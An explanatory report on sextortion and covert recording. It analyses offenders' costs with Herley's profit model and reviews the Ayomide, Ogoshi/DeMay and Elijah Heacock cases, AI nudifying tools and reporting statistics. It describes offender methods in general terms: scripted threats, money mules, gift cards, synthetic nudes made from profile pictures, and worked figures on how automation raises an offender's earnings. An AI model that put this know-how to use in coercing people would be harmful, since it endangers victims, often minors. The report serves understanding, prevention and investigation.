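# Sextortion and covert recording: how AI and automation lower the cost of coercion

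## What sexual extortion and covert recording are, and what they cost the offender

Sextortion, short for sexual extortion, is blackmail with sexual images or information. The offender threatens to expose the victim unless the victim pays, sends more images or obeys some other order. The victim may have sent the image to a supposed admirer, or someone may have stolen it, recorded it in secret or faked it. NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), a leaflet from a US police-training centre, includes "real, stolen, or AI-generated" images in its definition. Anti-corruption campaigners use the word differently, to mean officials, teachers or employers demanding sex in return for a permit, a grade or a job. Some child-protection bodies avoid the word altogether. ECPAT's *Overview Terminology Guidelines 2025* recommends "sexual extortion" instead, on the grounds that the short form hides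 the exploitation of a child and risks making light of it.

Offenders have three main aims. In financial sextortion they want money, and many of their victims are teenage boys. Others want more sexual material, and every picture a victim sends to placate them strengthens the offender's hold. A third group acts out of cruelty or a wish for control, pressing children to hurt themselves or to abuse other children. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of such crimes through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists more than 80,000 reports of sextortion for that year and more than 3,000 of "sadistic online exploitation". NCMEC (2026) put reports of financial sextortion alone at more than 50,000.

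Sextortion is a form of image-based sexual abuse, which means making, taking or sharing sexual images of a person without consent, or threatening to share them. Covert recording means filming or photographing people without their knowledge, with a hidden, worn or hacked camera or by capturing a video call. It is also image-based sexual abuse when the images are sexual. Some offenders keep the recordings, while others share them or use them for blackmail. A synthetic nude is a sexual image of a real person that an AI system made or altered, and a nudifying tool is software that turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into one. An abuser can now use any photo. Until recently, as Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traces of Abuse*, an abuser needed access to an intimate picture, or the time and skill to fake one in a photo editor.

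### Five stages of work

Criminologists often break an offence into steps, a method they call crime script analysis. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a study of a related online fraud, describes a standard script of nine scenes, from preparation to exit. Five stages are enough for sextortion: finding a target, making contact, obtaining leverage (the image that makes the threat frightening), threatening, and collecting.

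Offenders once had to find targets by reading people's profiles one at a time. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes offenders who study a person's interests on social media before messaging them. Two brothers in Lagos, Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, looked up where their targets lived, studied and worked, and who their relatives and friends were. The brothers had more than 100 victims, at least 11 of them minors.

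An offender needs a believable account to contact targets. The Ogoshis bought hacked accounts and posed as young women. Romance scammers, who court their victims before steering them into fake investments, also pay for disguises. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study based on interviews with people from that trade, found that scammers often set up profiles with IDs costing $70 to $100. An offender can use one account for many targets, so its cost per target falls as the offender writes to more people, but the hours spent chatting with each target do not fall in the same way.

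Most of those hours used to go into obtaining leverage, because the offender had to win enough of a stranger's trust to get them to undress. In the scam compounds described in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 87% of the workforce does nothing but open conversations and build trust, which is much the same labour, though for a different fraud. An NCMEC official told Axios (*AI's darkest turn*, 2025) that in the blackmail of children, contact used to last days or even years, and that NCMEC noticed it getting much faster in late 2023. FinCEN now describes it as taking minutes. Much of this change may have come from offenders asking for a nude picture, or offering to swap one, soon after saying hello. That saves days of courtship and needs no new software, although Axios reported the change in an article about AI. Covert recording also avoided the courtship, but it was physically risky because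 the offender had to get close to the victim or plant a camera in a room.

Making the threat takes less work, though some offenders put effort into it. The Ogoshis made collages that put the explicit picture beside photos of the victim's school, family and friends, to show the victim who would receive it.

Collecting the money is hard. Minors seldom have much, and FinCEN describes offender and victim haggling before they settle on a sum, typically $10 to $50 from a minor and $500 to $2,500 from an adult. The offender then usually demands more. An offender abroad also needs money mules, people who receive the payments in their own accounts and send them on, typically keeping 20%. According to a US indictment, one group with members in Delaware and Côte d'Ivoire tried to extort about $6.9 million from thousands of people and got about $1.9 million through payment apps alone. To cash that out,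 the group used bank withdrawals, postal money orders, and parcels of phones and luxury clothing shipped overseas. Wyss and colleagues know of no effect of generative AI on this last stage.

### When an attempt pays

For an offender who wants money, the stages come together in one condition. Let *p* be the chance that a target pays, *S* the average sum the offender receives from those who do, and *C* the cost per attempt: the time and money spent on each person targeted, whether or not that person pays. An attempt is worth making when

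*p* × *S* > *C*.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) states that for any crime committed for profit, the average gain across failed and successful attempts must exceed the cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash.

If the average payment is $500 and an attempt costs $5, both invented figures, the offender breaks even when 1 target in 100 pays. At $0.50 per attempt, 1 in 1,000 is enough. The size of the payment affects the break-even rate just as much. In the table below, the two costs are still invented, the middle row deducts the mules' 20% from the payment, and the bottom row uses a payment from FinCEN's range for minors.

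| Offender receives per payment | Break-even at $5 an attempt | Break-even at $0.50 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $400 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 800 |
| $30 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 60 |

If each attempt costs $5, blackmailing children for $30 each pays poorly unless the offender can return to the same child repeatedly, which may be part of the reason so many do.

The condition treats all targets alike, but real offenders choose among them, and the less work choosing takes, the more people they can attack. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, analyses this choice for advance-fee emails that promise a share of an African fortune. In one collection of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds, although the country's name is widely associated with fraud. Sending the emails costs almost nothing,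 but a person must correspond with everyone who answers, and a target who backs out at the last moment takes nearly as much work as one who pays. Herley argues that the absurd story filters targets without extra work, because it puts off almost everyone who would have backed out later and leaves the few who might pay.

In his example, a scammer shown one person who would pay and one who would not can pick the payer nine times in ten, and each success brings a net gain of nine times the cost of an attempt. If 1 person in 10 would pay, the most profitable plan is to approach about a quarter of the population, which catches 82% of the payers. If only 1 in 100 would pay, the best plan is to approach 1.6% of the population, which catches 34% of them. A tenfold drop in the share of people who would pay therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

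Herley's formula can also be applied to a fall in cost, though he does not work through that case. Suppose the same scammer has 100,000 potential targets, 1 in 100 of whom would pay, and that each payment is $500 and each attempt costs $50, both invented figures. His best plan is to approach about 1,600 people, of whom 340 pay. If the cost falls to $5, his best plan is to approach about 18,800 people, of whom 818 pay. The number who pay rises about 2.4 times, while the number approached rises more than eleven times. In sextortion, many of the people approached are threatened even if they never pay, so cheaper attempts can cause a great deal of harm that is not reflected in the offender's takings.

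The model fits sextortion with some adjustment. The friend request filters targets as the Nigerian email does, and the request for a picture filters them again, since anyone who refuses gives the offender nothing to threaten with. Synthetic nudes can remove that second filter by letting the offender threaten people who refuse, who were previously a waste of time. FinCEN, citing law enforcement, reports that offenders have used manipulated pictures against people who refused to send real ones. It is less clear whether this is profitable, because a person who knows the picture is fake may be less willing to pay, and if *p* falls as far as *C*, the offender has gained nothing.

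Two of Herley's other assumptions need caution. He treats the risk of arrest as negligible, which is roughly right on average. FinCEN reports that Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, received 8,483 tips about sextortion between October 2021 and July 2025 and made 232 arrests, with 16 convictions. But a US court sentenced each of the Ogoshis to 210 months in prison after a 17-year-old victim died. Herley also models only profit. An offender who wants images or obedience may spend weeks on one child for no money, and cheaper tools let him do more with his time rather than his budget.

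Defenders can use the same arithmetic. Herley suggests feeding scammers plausible targets who will never pay, so that real victims take longer to find. Filters that stop a message before anyone reads it lower *p*, and a payment app that blocks a mule's account lowers *S*.

### AI and ordinary automation

Software can reduce the work each attempt takes, even without AI. Ordinary automation means programs that repeatedly carry out fixed instructions, such as bulk email tools, malware that copies files or switches on a camera, and tools that try lists of likely passwords until one opens an account. In this setting, AI means systems that generate something new for each target, either a picture of that person or a conversation with them.

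The best-measured case of cheap sextortion is entirely of the older kind. From 2018, spammers sent emails falsely claiming to have hacked the recipient's computer and filmed the recipient watching pornography, and demanded Bitcoin. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston et al., 2019) examined 4.3 million of these emails, extracted 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, and traced payments to the 245 that had received money. After excluding transfers that did not look like ransom payments, it estimated that the spammers received at least about $1.3 million over 11 months, most of it probably controlled by a single person or group.

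The spammers had cut nearly every stage. They did not choose targets or hold conversations, and their leverage was a bluff. To make it convincing, many emails quoted one of the recipient's real passwords, and when the researchers checked a sample, about half turned up in public collections of leaked data. An earlier study that Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite put the price of spam at $100 to $500 per million messages, or at most a twentieth of a cent each. With a $500 demand, that breaks even at one payer in a million. (Nobody can read the true success rate off the study, because a spam filter had caught all 4.3 million emails before they reached anyone. The money came from people who received other copies.)

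Herley calls an attack "scalable" if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Writing in 2014, he stressed that few attacks qualify, because any attack that needs separate effort for each target is excluded, and he counted labour-intensive manipulation among those. Generated pictures and conversation could reduce that separate effort, which is why they could matter more than another improvement in bulk email. Wyss and colleagues argue that an offender with a public photo of someone can now skip the exchange of pictures and go straight to the threat. They base this on scenarios constructed from earlier research and reported cases, which show that the shortcut exists but not how many offenders use it.

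### Reports and victims

Most figures about sextortion count reports to authorities rather than victims. A company, a parent and a school can all report the same case, and some victims tell nobody. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports about all forms of child sexual exploitation, of which about 5,700 came directly from victims. Nearly all the rest came from technology companies, and five companies sent more than three quarters of the industry's reports. The count therefore depends heavily on what a few firms look for. NCMEC warns that some encrypted platforms report little or nothing, and that offenders are moving conversations to such apps sooner.

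Changes in the law also affect the number of reports. Reports of online enticement, the category that includes sextortion, rose by 158% in 2025. NCMEC links the rise to the REPORT Act, a 2024 US law that requires companies to report enticement, as they already had to do for abuse images. Reports of financial sextortion rose from more than 36,000 to more than 50,000 in the same year. These increases probably reflect both more crime and more reporting, but we can't tell from the totals how much is due to each. The file counts also include many duplicates. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted were unique, and pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. The FBI's figures for 2024, nearly 55,000 reports and $33.5 million in losses, combine sextortion with other extortion.

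Counts of reports that mention AI need the most careful interpretation. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse images in data meant for training AI models, and these reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. Of the remaining reports, just over 182,000 concerned people who possessed AI-generated abuse images, made them or tried to, none of which requires threatening anyone. In an international review of AI risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the use of AI for blackmail and intimate imagery as well documented, but say that data on how common it is are limited.

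## A scammer in Lagos and a teenager in Canada: extortion done by hand

Victims of financial sextortion rarely find out who was writing to them. In one case, reporters for the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, and FRONTLINE, a US documentary series, interviewed both the victim, a Canadian boy, and the Nigerian student who blackmailed him. FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), by the AP's Erika Kinetz, tells their story. Kinetz met the student, a man in his early 20s, in Lagos, where he agreed to talk if she published only his first name, Ayomide. He showed the reporters his chat histories from some of his successful scams, including this one.

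The victim was 15 at the time and 18 when the story appeared in November 2026, so the crime happened between late 2022 and late 2024. He had never told his family.

### From a follow to a gift card

Ayomide ran a TikTok account as "Ava", supposedly a young woman, and followed hundreds of foreign men and boys. He estimated that of every 50 people he followed, about 10 followed him back, and 5 of those were willing to chat (Ogunsemore, 2026, *Yahoo boy poses as woman to blackmail, extort Canadian teenager*). Following someone takes one tap, and he wrote only to people who had followed him back, so he spent almost no effort on the other 40. This filtered his targets much as the absurd story in the Nigerian emails Herley describes filters their readers.

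The scammer opened conversations with a few stock questions and then asked to continue on another app. He used Zangi, an encrypted messenger, with the Canadian boy. He probably needed a second app because TikTok didn't let users exchange images in direct messages until 2025.

Ayomide got his leverage by sending the boy a nude picture from the internet, passing it off as Ava's, and talking him into sending one back. The picture cost him nothing, and he could use it again on the next target.

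The threats took more work. The reporters examined more than 200 WhatsApp messages that Ayomide sent the boy, many of them threatening to publish the picture or send it to his family, friends and employer. One dwelt on how disappointed his mother would be. Ayomide also sent the boy's own personal details back to him, with a screenshot of his TikTok followers. The Ogoshi brothers had researched their victims' schools and relatives to make their collages. A screenshot takes seconds, and it showed the boy, much as the collages had shown the brothers' victims, that the blackmailer knew whom to send the picture to.

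The boy paid $500 and asked whether they could now go their separate ways. Ayomide answered, "Not just yet. This isn't that simple." The boy said he paid nearly $2,000 in all. Ayomide sent more than 100 messages over 11 days, and the boy eventually stopped replying. Ayomide told the AP that he never released the picture. That would make sense if he only wanted money, because publishing it would have lost him his leverage, but his word is the only evidence.

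Ayomide took payment in gift cards, including Apple and Steam cards. A victim can buy one in a shop and send the code in a message, and the recipient doesn't need a bank account. Ayomide said he got a few hundred dollars from the boy, far less than the boy remembers paying. He may have been playing down the crime. Both figures could also be right if he lost part of the cards' value in turning them into cash.

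NigerianEye's *How Nigerian student reportedly blackmailed Canadian teen with unclad photos* (2026) adds that Ayomide was training as a barber alongside his computer science course. He told the reporters that he liked cutting hair better than running scams, but that it did not earn him enough to cover his rent and university fees. He also said he felt bad about the boy and would apologise if he could. The victim replied that he could not take an apology from a "master manipulator" seriously. About a year after Ayomide promised to stop, the reporters found that he had teamed up with a group of scammers at his university.

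### The trade around him

Nigerians call online scammers Yahoo Boys. Ayomide learned blackmail from friends, as did others the reporters met. Kinetz reports in the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* that blackmail scripts and tips circulate openly online and among friends. An offender who copies a script doesn't have to work out what frightens people, and needs no software beyond a phone's paste function.

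Some beginners join what Nigerians call a Hustle Kingdom, a group of young men who live and work together under an experienced scammer. He guides them and takes a cut of what they earn. Universities have also become training grounds.

404 Media's *How Cyber Sleuths Tracked a Nigerian Scammer to His Doorstep* (2026) describes how two scam researchers, Erin West and Paul Raffile, posed as a young person on Instagram and Snapchat and began receiving suspicious messages within a couple of days. The scammers pretended to be young women, often using photos stolen from models on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. West and Raffile sent them a link to a fake payment page that recorded their IP addresses. The addresses pointed to Lagos, and the two researchers then flew there.

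They accompanied a scammer to a spiritual leader's hut outside the city. The scammer brought a photo of his victim and one of the person he was impersonating. For two and a half hours, the spiritual leader ground herbs, made talismans and sacrificed an animal so that the scammer would make more money. Someone using software to extort thousands of people would be unlikely to spend that long on one victim.

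The researchers also identified a scammer who called himself Big Dollar. He had asked to move the chat to WhatsApp, which showed them his phone number and helped them identify him. He refused to meet them. West told him by phone that they knew where he lived and would pass his details to the FBI, and around that time his social media accounts became inactive. West thinks people in this trade are not really afraid of arrest.

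Larger organisations have noticed the profits. Sextortion is attracting organised crime in West Africa and Southeast Asia, according to Interpol and the International Justice Mission, a nonprofit that works against trafficking and slavery. The International Justice Mission traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Such compounds already have large staffs who start conversations with strangers and build trust, so they can take up sextortion with few changes. These findings don't show how much of the world's sextortion the compounds carry out.

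In October 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced that a week of coordinated action against scam networks operating from West Africa had led to dozens of arrests, the rescue of more than 100 trafficking victims and the removal of more than 3.7 million accounts. The networks run many kinds of scam, so these figures are not specific to sextortion. But people could hardly have opened millions of accounts one at a time, and software that fills in sign-up forms is a likely explanation. If so, the larger networks were using ordinary automation to create fake accounts with less work.

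### Why some Nigerians accept it

Kinetz gives several explanations for the acceptance of scamming in Nigeria. More than 90% of Nigerian workers have no stable, formal job, and for many people scamming is another way to get by. Scammers often think of it as temporary, until they finish university or have saved enough to start in a legitimate trade. Hit songs celebrate Yahoo Boys, and videos present scamming rich Westerners as a quick route to wealth. Adedeji Oyenuga, a criminologist at Lagos State University, told the reporters that there is no shame in being a Yahoo Boy: "There is pride." Some people also attribute this acceptance to the legacy of colonialism.

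Poverty explains the temptation of the money better than it explains the pride, since most people without formal jobs do not blackmail anyone. The songs and the resentment of the West may explain more of the pride. Ayomide fits the economic explanation best. He called himself a "soft boy" and talked about needing to earn, and he seemed to Kinetz out of place in the nightclubs where young men throw money at the crowd.

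Oyenuga's scammers are proud, but Ola Olukoyede, chairman of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), Nigeria's anti-fraud agency, called them a "national shame" and said that Nigeria would no longer be a safe haven for fraudsters. The EFCC has also given some practical help, including in the case against the Ogoshi brothers.

### Jordan DeMay and the men who moved the money

The boy who died in the Ogoshi case was Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old from Marquette, Michigan. In March 2022, someone he believed was a pretty girl his age contacted him on Instagram and sent him sexual pictures to coax him into sending his own. According to KIOS's *FBI director urges Nigeria to do more* (2024), a US public radio report, he paid $300 and the blackmailers demanded more. BBC's *Dead in 6 hours* reports that he took his own life less than six hours after the exchange began.

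The method was similar to Ayomide's, but much faster. In another American case, reported by USA TODAY, the blackmailers sent a teenager more than 200 messages in 19 hours, or about one every six minutes. Sending threats at that rate takes the full attention of at least one person and leaves the victim little time to think or ask for help.

DeMay's payment also took a more complicated route than a gift card would. Five men in Georgia and Alabama received money from victims through online payment systems. According to FOX 17's *5 plead guilty for money laundering aiding deadly sextortion scheme*, they kept the usual 20% and sent the rest as Bitcoin to a middleman in Nigeria, who took his own share before paying the extortionists. The five called him "The Plug", according to the US Department of Justice (2025). At that rate, a $300 payment would leave $240 for the middleman and the extortionists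 to split.

Prosecutors said the five had received more than $178,000 from sextortion victims, the radio station WWJ reported. A fifth of that is about $35,600, or roughly $7,000 for each of the five. The crime carries up to 20 years in prison.

Extortionists who collect gift cards don't need money mules, but those in Nigeria use both. The AP identified three PayPal accounts that mules used to move money for them. PayPal said it had deleted all three shortly after they were created. Quick deletion limits how much money can pass through an account, but how much that hurts the extortionist depends on how easily his mules can open another.

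The Department of Justice's *Ogoshi Brothers Sentenced To Lengthy Prison Terms In Sextortion Scheme* gives the dates of the prosecutions. US prosecutors charged the two brothers and a third Nigerian, Ezekiel Robert, in November 2022. Nigeria extradited the brothers in August 2023. They pleaded guilty in April 2024, and a US court sentenced them that September, almost two and a half years after DeMay's death. A Nigerian court ordered Robert's extradition in March 2024, but he appealed, and in September 2024 the appeal was before Nigeria's High Court. The charges against him remain unproven.

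The case against the five men in the United States took much less time and required no extradition. Prosecutors made the indictment public in August 2024, and all five had pleaded guilty by 2 April 2025. Relying on American mules therefore makes an extortionist abroad more vulnerable, because American police can easily reach the mules even if they can't reach him.

The brothers' case moved faster than similar ones. Nigeria extradited two more men in August 2026, both accused of extortion that led to a teenager's death. One of them reached a US court three years after his indictment and almost five years after the alleged offence, according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency. Both are presumed innocent. Côte d'Ivoire tries its citizens at home rather than extraditing them. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths*, Ivorian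 courts sentenced five men to ten years each in June and July 2026 over the deaths of two American boys in 2021. Eight more defendants were awaiting trial there in December 2026.

These heavy sentences show that offenders in West Africa can be punished. But they come years after the crime, mostly in cases where a child has died. Ayomide's victim told nobody, and a student worried about next month's rent may not think much about a trial five years away.

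### What AI had to do with it

Ayomide's known equipment was a phone, free apps, a stranger's nude picture and gift cards. Ogunsemore and NigerianEye mention no AI in their accounts of his method, and 404 Media mentions none in its account of the scammers near Lagos. The case shows that he didn't need AI, but the lack of any mention doesn't prove that he never used it. Free chatbots were available for most of the period in which the crime could have happened, a computer science student would have known about them, and a message written with a chatbot's help would look like any other in a chat history.

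Older cases are more conclusive. DeMay died in March 2022, before the public had ChatGPT or free, capable image generators. The group in Delaware and Côte d'Ivoire tried to extort $6.9 million between May 2020 and December 2022 and reached thousands of people in three countries, according to the Department of Justice's *Delaware Woman Arrested for International Sextortion and Money Laundering Scheme*. The FBI counted at least 12,600 victims under 18 between October 2021 and March 2023. So financial sextortion was already a large international business when generative AI was new. KIOS noted in its 2024 report that criminals also use AI to create fake pictures for the scam, but this was a general remark, not part of its account of the DeMay case.

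The trade has grown since. NCMEC, which began tracking financial sextortion in 2022, received more than 36,000 reports in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025, or 137 a day. It had received more than 40,000 by August 2026, a pace that would bring the year's total to about 60,000 if the count ran to the end of August, or nearly 69,000 if it stopped at the end of July. Some of the rise may again come from changes in reporting. Among reports from the public where NCMEC knew the sender's relationship to the victim, 94% came from the child or a parent.

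The totals don't show how much of this growth is due to AI, even though the two rose together, because they combine cases where the extortionist generated a picture with cases where the extortionist talked a boy into sending one. Manual extortion also grew because scammers teach their friends, scripts circulate freely, and organised groups have moved in.

Ayomide already had his targets, his disguise and his bait for next to nothing, so a generated photo of Ava would have saved him very little. It might have been harder to expose, since a suspicious boy can search the internet for a stolen photo. Nigerians also have less need of a machine to write their English than extortionists in many other countries, because English is Nigeria's official language. Ayomide mainly spent time, so that is where AI could have saved him more.

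Some invented figures give an idea of how much. Suppose 1 in 50 of the people who chat with him pays, and he receives $300. His own rate is 5 conversations from every 50 follows, so he must follow 500 people to have 50 conversations. Suppose also that each of the 49 failed conversations takes 20 minutes, and that the successful one takes 200 messages at 3 minutes each.

| | Hours of work | Earnings per hour |
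|---|---|---|
| He does all the talking himself | about 26 | about $11 |
| Software handles the 49 failures | 10 | $30 |

In this example, he spends more than 60% of his time on people who never pay. A chatbot that could talk to them convincingly would nearly triple his hourly earnings without adding any victims, though he would probably use the saved time to look for more. A synthetic nude would instead give him something to threaten the other 49 with.

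## Elijah Heacock: blackmail with an AI-generated nude

Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky, took his own life in February 2025 after someone sent him nude pictures of himself and demanded $3,000 to keep them private. His parents say the pictures were AI-generated. If they are right, the blackmailer didn't need to talk Elijah into sending a nude picture, which is how Ayomide got one from the Canadian boy.

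WKU Public Radio's *There's never enough money that can be sent for this to stop* (2025) gives the fullest account of the evening. On Thursday 27 February, Elijah's mother, Shannon Heacock, picked him up from school in a new Jeep, his first car. Just before bedtime, they made plans to go out for coffee in the morning. That night he texted his best friend to ask for a loan. The friend had $8 in his payment app, thought nothing of it and fell asleep. Elijah sent the blackmailer $50, which came from an older brother, according to the Courier Journal's *The enemy has upgraded* (2025). The blackmailer replied that it was not enough. Elijah's twin sister found him at 11:30 p.m., and he died the next day.

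The Courier Journal reports that Elijah attempted suicide within an hour of receiving the threats. Jordan DeMay died less than six hours after his first exchange with the Ogoshi brothers. The two times aren't quite comparable, because Elijah's hour starts with the threats and the blackmailer may have contacted him earlier.

The $3,000 demand was unusually high. FinCEN's typical range for minors is $10 to $50, and $3,000 is above even its range for adults. It may have been a starting point, since these offenders haggle. The $50 that Elijah managed to send was as much as they typically get from a child, though he had no way of knowing that. His father, John Burnett, said the blackmailer also threatened to harm the family (Forrester, 2025, *Death of Kentucky teen sparks investigation into possible sextortion scheme*).

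### What investigators have said

Nobody disputes that Elijah was blackmailed. K105's *Glasgow PD issues statement on sextortion after 16-year-old commits suicide* reports that detectives found messages on his phone demanding $3,000. In *A year after loss, vigil honors Eli Heacock in Glasgow* (Wilson, 2026), Adam Bow, a sheriff's deputy who had once worked with an FBI task force on crimes against children, said a quick look through the messages was enough to recognise sextortion. Investigators put the phone in airplane mode so nobody could erase anything on it remotely.

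It is less certain how the blackmailer got the pictures. WKU Public Radio reports as fact that they were AI-generated, but quotes no investigator on the point. *AI-powered 'nudify' apps fuel deadly wave of digital blackmail*, an article in The Star from the news agency AFP, calls the picture "apparently" AI-generated. Bow called the case nearly "a textbook case" but said he couldn't discuss specifics while it was active. Shannon Heacock told the Courier Journal that the family knew "for a fact" that the pictures were AI-generated. She explained to Crimmins (2025), in *Out of tragedy usually comes the most meaningful changes*, that the skin complexion and other details did not look like her son. A parent is well placed to spot a fake picture of her child, but she could still be deceived by a good fake or mistake a poor photo for one, so a forensic report would be better evidence.

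The Barren County Sheriff's Office is investigating the death, and Bow told Crimmins that the FBI was investigating the sextortion in parallel. The FBI's Louisville office would neither confirm nor deny this, according to WBKO's *Officials investigating possible sextortion case after teen's death* (2025). Burnett said the FBI had told the family that a network might be responsible.

Eighteen months after Elijah's death, *Shannon Heacock advocates for more social media regulations* (Horsley, 2026) mentioned no arrest. His name is also absent from EconoTimes' account of the deaths that the US Justice Department had linked to offenders in Côte d'Ivoire and Nigeria by December 2026. AI should not be blamed for this delay. Riley Basford, a 15-year-old from New York State named in that account, died in March 2021 after being blackmailed by people who had posed as a woman in the usual way. In July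 2026, more than five years later, an Ivorian court sentenced three men over his death.

Kentucky changed its law within weeks of Elijah's death. Senate Bill 73 made sexual extortion a felony and, according to Crimmins, allows prosecutors to charge the offender with assault or murder if the victim attempts suicide as a result. WKU Public Radio reports that the law also requires schools and police agencies to teach about the crime. The harsher penalties affect only offenders whom Kentucky can find and bring to court, but the lessons could help even when the offender is abroad. Elijah's parents had never heard of sextortion, and he may not have known what to do.

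### A profile picture is enough

In October 2026 Cybertip.ca, Canada's national tipline for online child sexual exploitation, warned of the method the Heacocks describe. Offenders used to coax or trick young people into sending explicit pictures. *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* (Desai, 2026) reports that the tipline now sees them "increasingly bypassing this step" and making a fake, often from just a profile picture. Teenagers told the tipline that the photos came from their accounts on Instagram, Telegram, X, Discord and other services.

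Wyss and colleagues had described this shortcut in an invented scenario. The Canadian warning shows that offenders are using it on real children, though it gives no figures.

An alert from Cybertip.ca that predates the October warning described offenders who superimposed a young person's face on a nude picture or video and demanded money or gift cards. The tipline considered this a new tactic at the time. Rebecca Portnoff, head of data science at Thorn, a US nonprofit that fights online child sexual exploitation, said in CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes* that making such a picture no longer takes any technical ability.

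Only about 5 of every 50 people Ayomide followed would chat, and he could blackmail only those who also sent him a picture. Most of the 50 probably had a profile picture. With a nudifying tool, he could have threatened anyone whose face he could see, even if they refused to chat or undress, provided the app delivered a stranger's message.

The blackmailer must still reach the victim, make the threat believable and collect the money. Shannon Heacock told Horsley that the person who wrote to her son knew details of his life from social media and school websites. The Ogoshi brothers did similar research on their victims in 2022, so this research doesn't need AI, although software could speed it up.

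The standard advice to teenagers, never to send a nude, doesn't protect against this version of the crime. Cybertip.ca suggests making accounts private and thinking about who will see photos of children before posting them. A private account hides both the photo a blackmailer would alter and the list of friends he would threaten to send it to. It works less well when a school, sports club or relative has also posted a photo.

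### Counting fakes and counting blackmail

Some people who make synthetic nudes of children don't want money, and many are classmates. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a survey in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had made explicit AI pictures of other children. A count of fakes therefore does not measure blackmail, because some fakes are made for other reasons and many blackmailers use real pictures.

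The best recent British figures come from Report Remove, a service that lets under-18s report nude or sexual pictures of themselves and ask for help getting them blocked or removed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, runs it with the helpline Childline. Since 2025, children have been able to say whether they believe a picture is fake. The foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the results.

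Report Remove, which counts blackmail separately, received 394 such reports in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026). It received more than 394 in the first six months of 2026, and 95% of the reports involved boys, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

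| Reports to Report Remove | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child believed at least one picture was fake | 397 | 420 |
| Of these, reports with illegal imagery | 221 | 268 |
| Blackmail | 394 | more than 394 |

Children were reporting suspected fakes in 2026 at slightly more than twice the previous year's rate. The Internet Watch Foundation writes that its analysts have "confirmed" more manipulated pictures in six months than in the whole of 2025. The analysts confirmed that the pictures were illegal, but relied on the children's reports that they were fake. The category also includes ordinary photo editing. Reports of every kind to the service rose by 66% in 2025, so some of the later increase in suspected fakes may come from more children knowing where to report.

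The figures 397 and 394 in the table are close by coincidence, and the two groups may have few children in common. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026), Report Remove received 1,894 reports in 2025 and confirmed illegal pictures in 1,175 of them. About 19% of the confirmed reports involved suspected fakes, and more than a third involved blackmail. If all 394 blackmail reports are among the confirmed ones, between 0 and 221 of them could have involved a fake. The number is probably towards the low end, because the foundation describes the 394 as cases in which the child had sent sexual images to the offender.

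Canada's numbers have the same limitation. Cybertip.ca processed close to 4,000 sexually explicit deepfake images and videos of children in one year, according to CTV News' *Tip of the iceberg*. One child may appear in many of these files, and the count doesn't show how often anyone demanded money.

American news reports sometimes cite sextortion figures alongside figures for reports involving generative AI. In its story about Elijah, CBS News reports more than 500,000 sextortion scams against minors in a year and more than 100,000 reports involving generative AI in part of 2025. The first figure probably covers all online enticement, because NCMEC's count of financial sextortion for 2024 was only a little over 36,000. The second may include reports that don't involve a threat.

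Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of financial sextortion reports that Thorn and NCMEC published in 2024. Where the offender's tactics were identifiable, 11% of the reports involved fabricated sexual pictures of the child. If that share had held in 2025, about 5,500 of NCMEC's 50,000 reports would have involved such pictures. The share has probably risen since, given what Cybertip.ca now sees, and the reports with enough detail to analyse may not be typical of the rest. Still, the figure suggests that fakes were already in regular use by 2024, though most blackmailers used something else.

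### What the shortcut hides from the police

A long courtship leaves evidence for investigators. For example, the researchers who tracked the scammer called Big Dollar got his phone number because he asked them to move the chat to WhatsApp. Wyss and colleagues argue that a blackmailer who starts with an AI-generated picture leaves fewer such leads. Their paper compares the traces left by offences committed with and without generative AI. A trace is anything an activity leaves behind that an investigator can use.

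In the older version of sextortion they describe, two people meet on a dating platform, move to a messaging app and exchange explicit pictures, and then one blackmails the other. An earlier study they cite found that most victims had dealt with their blackmailer on at least two platforms. Platforms ask for different details at registration, and investigators can combine them. A longer conversation also gives the offender more chances to reveal something by accident. In the newer version, the offender takes a photo from a public account and opens with the threat, so the police have only a short exchange on a single platform to work from.

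The nudifying tool leaves new evidence, but investigators usually need a suspect before they can get it. An offender's phone may hold the software, the victim's original photo and a copy of the generated image. The company behind the tool may have the offender's uploads, payment records and IP address. This evidence can therefore help convict a suspect the police have already identified, but it is much less useful for identifying one.

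If the police seized a nudifying service's servers, they could sometimes use the logs to identify its customers, including some who had never been suspects. But Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that offenders can also download an image generator and run it offline, leaving no company logs to seize.

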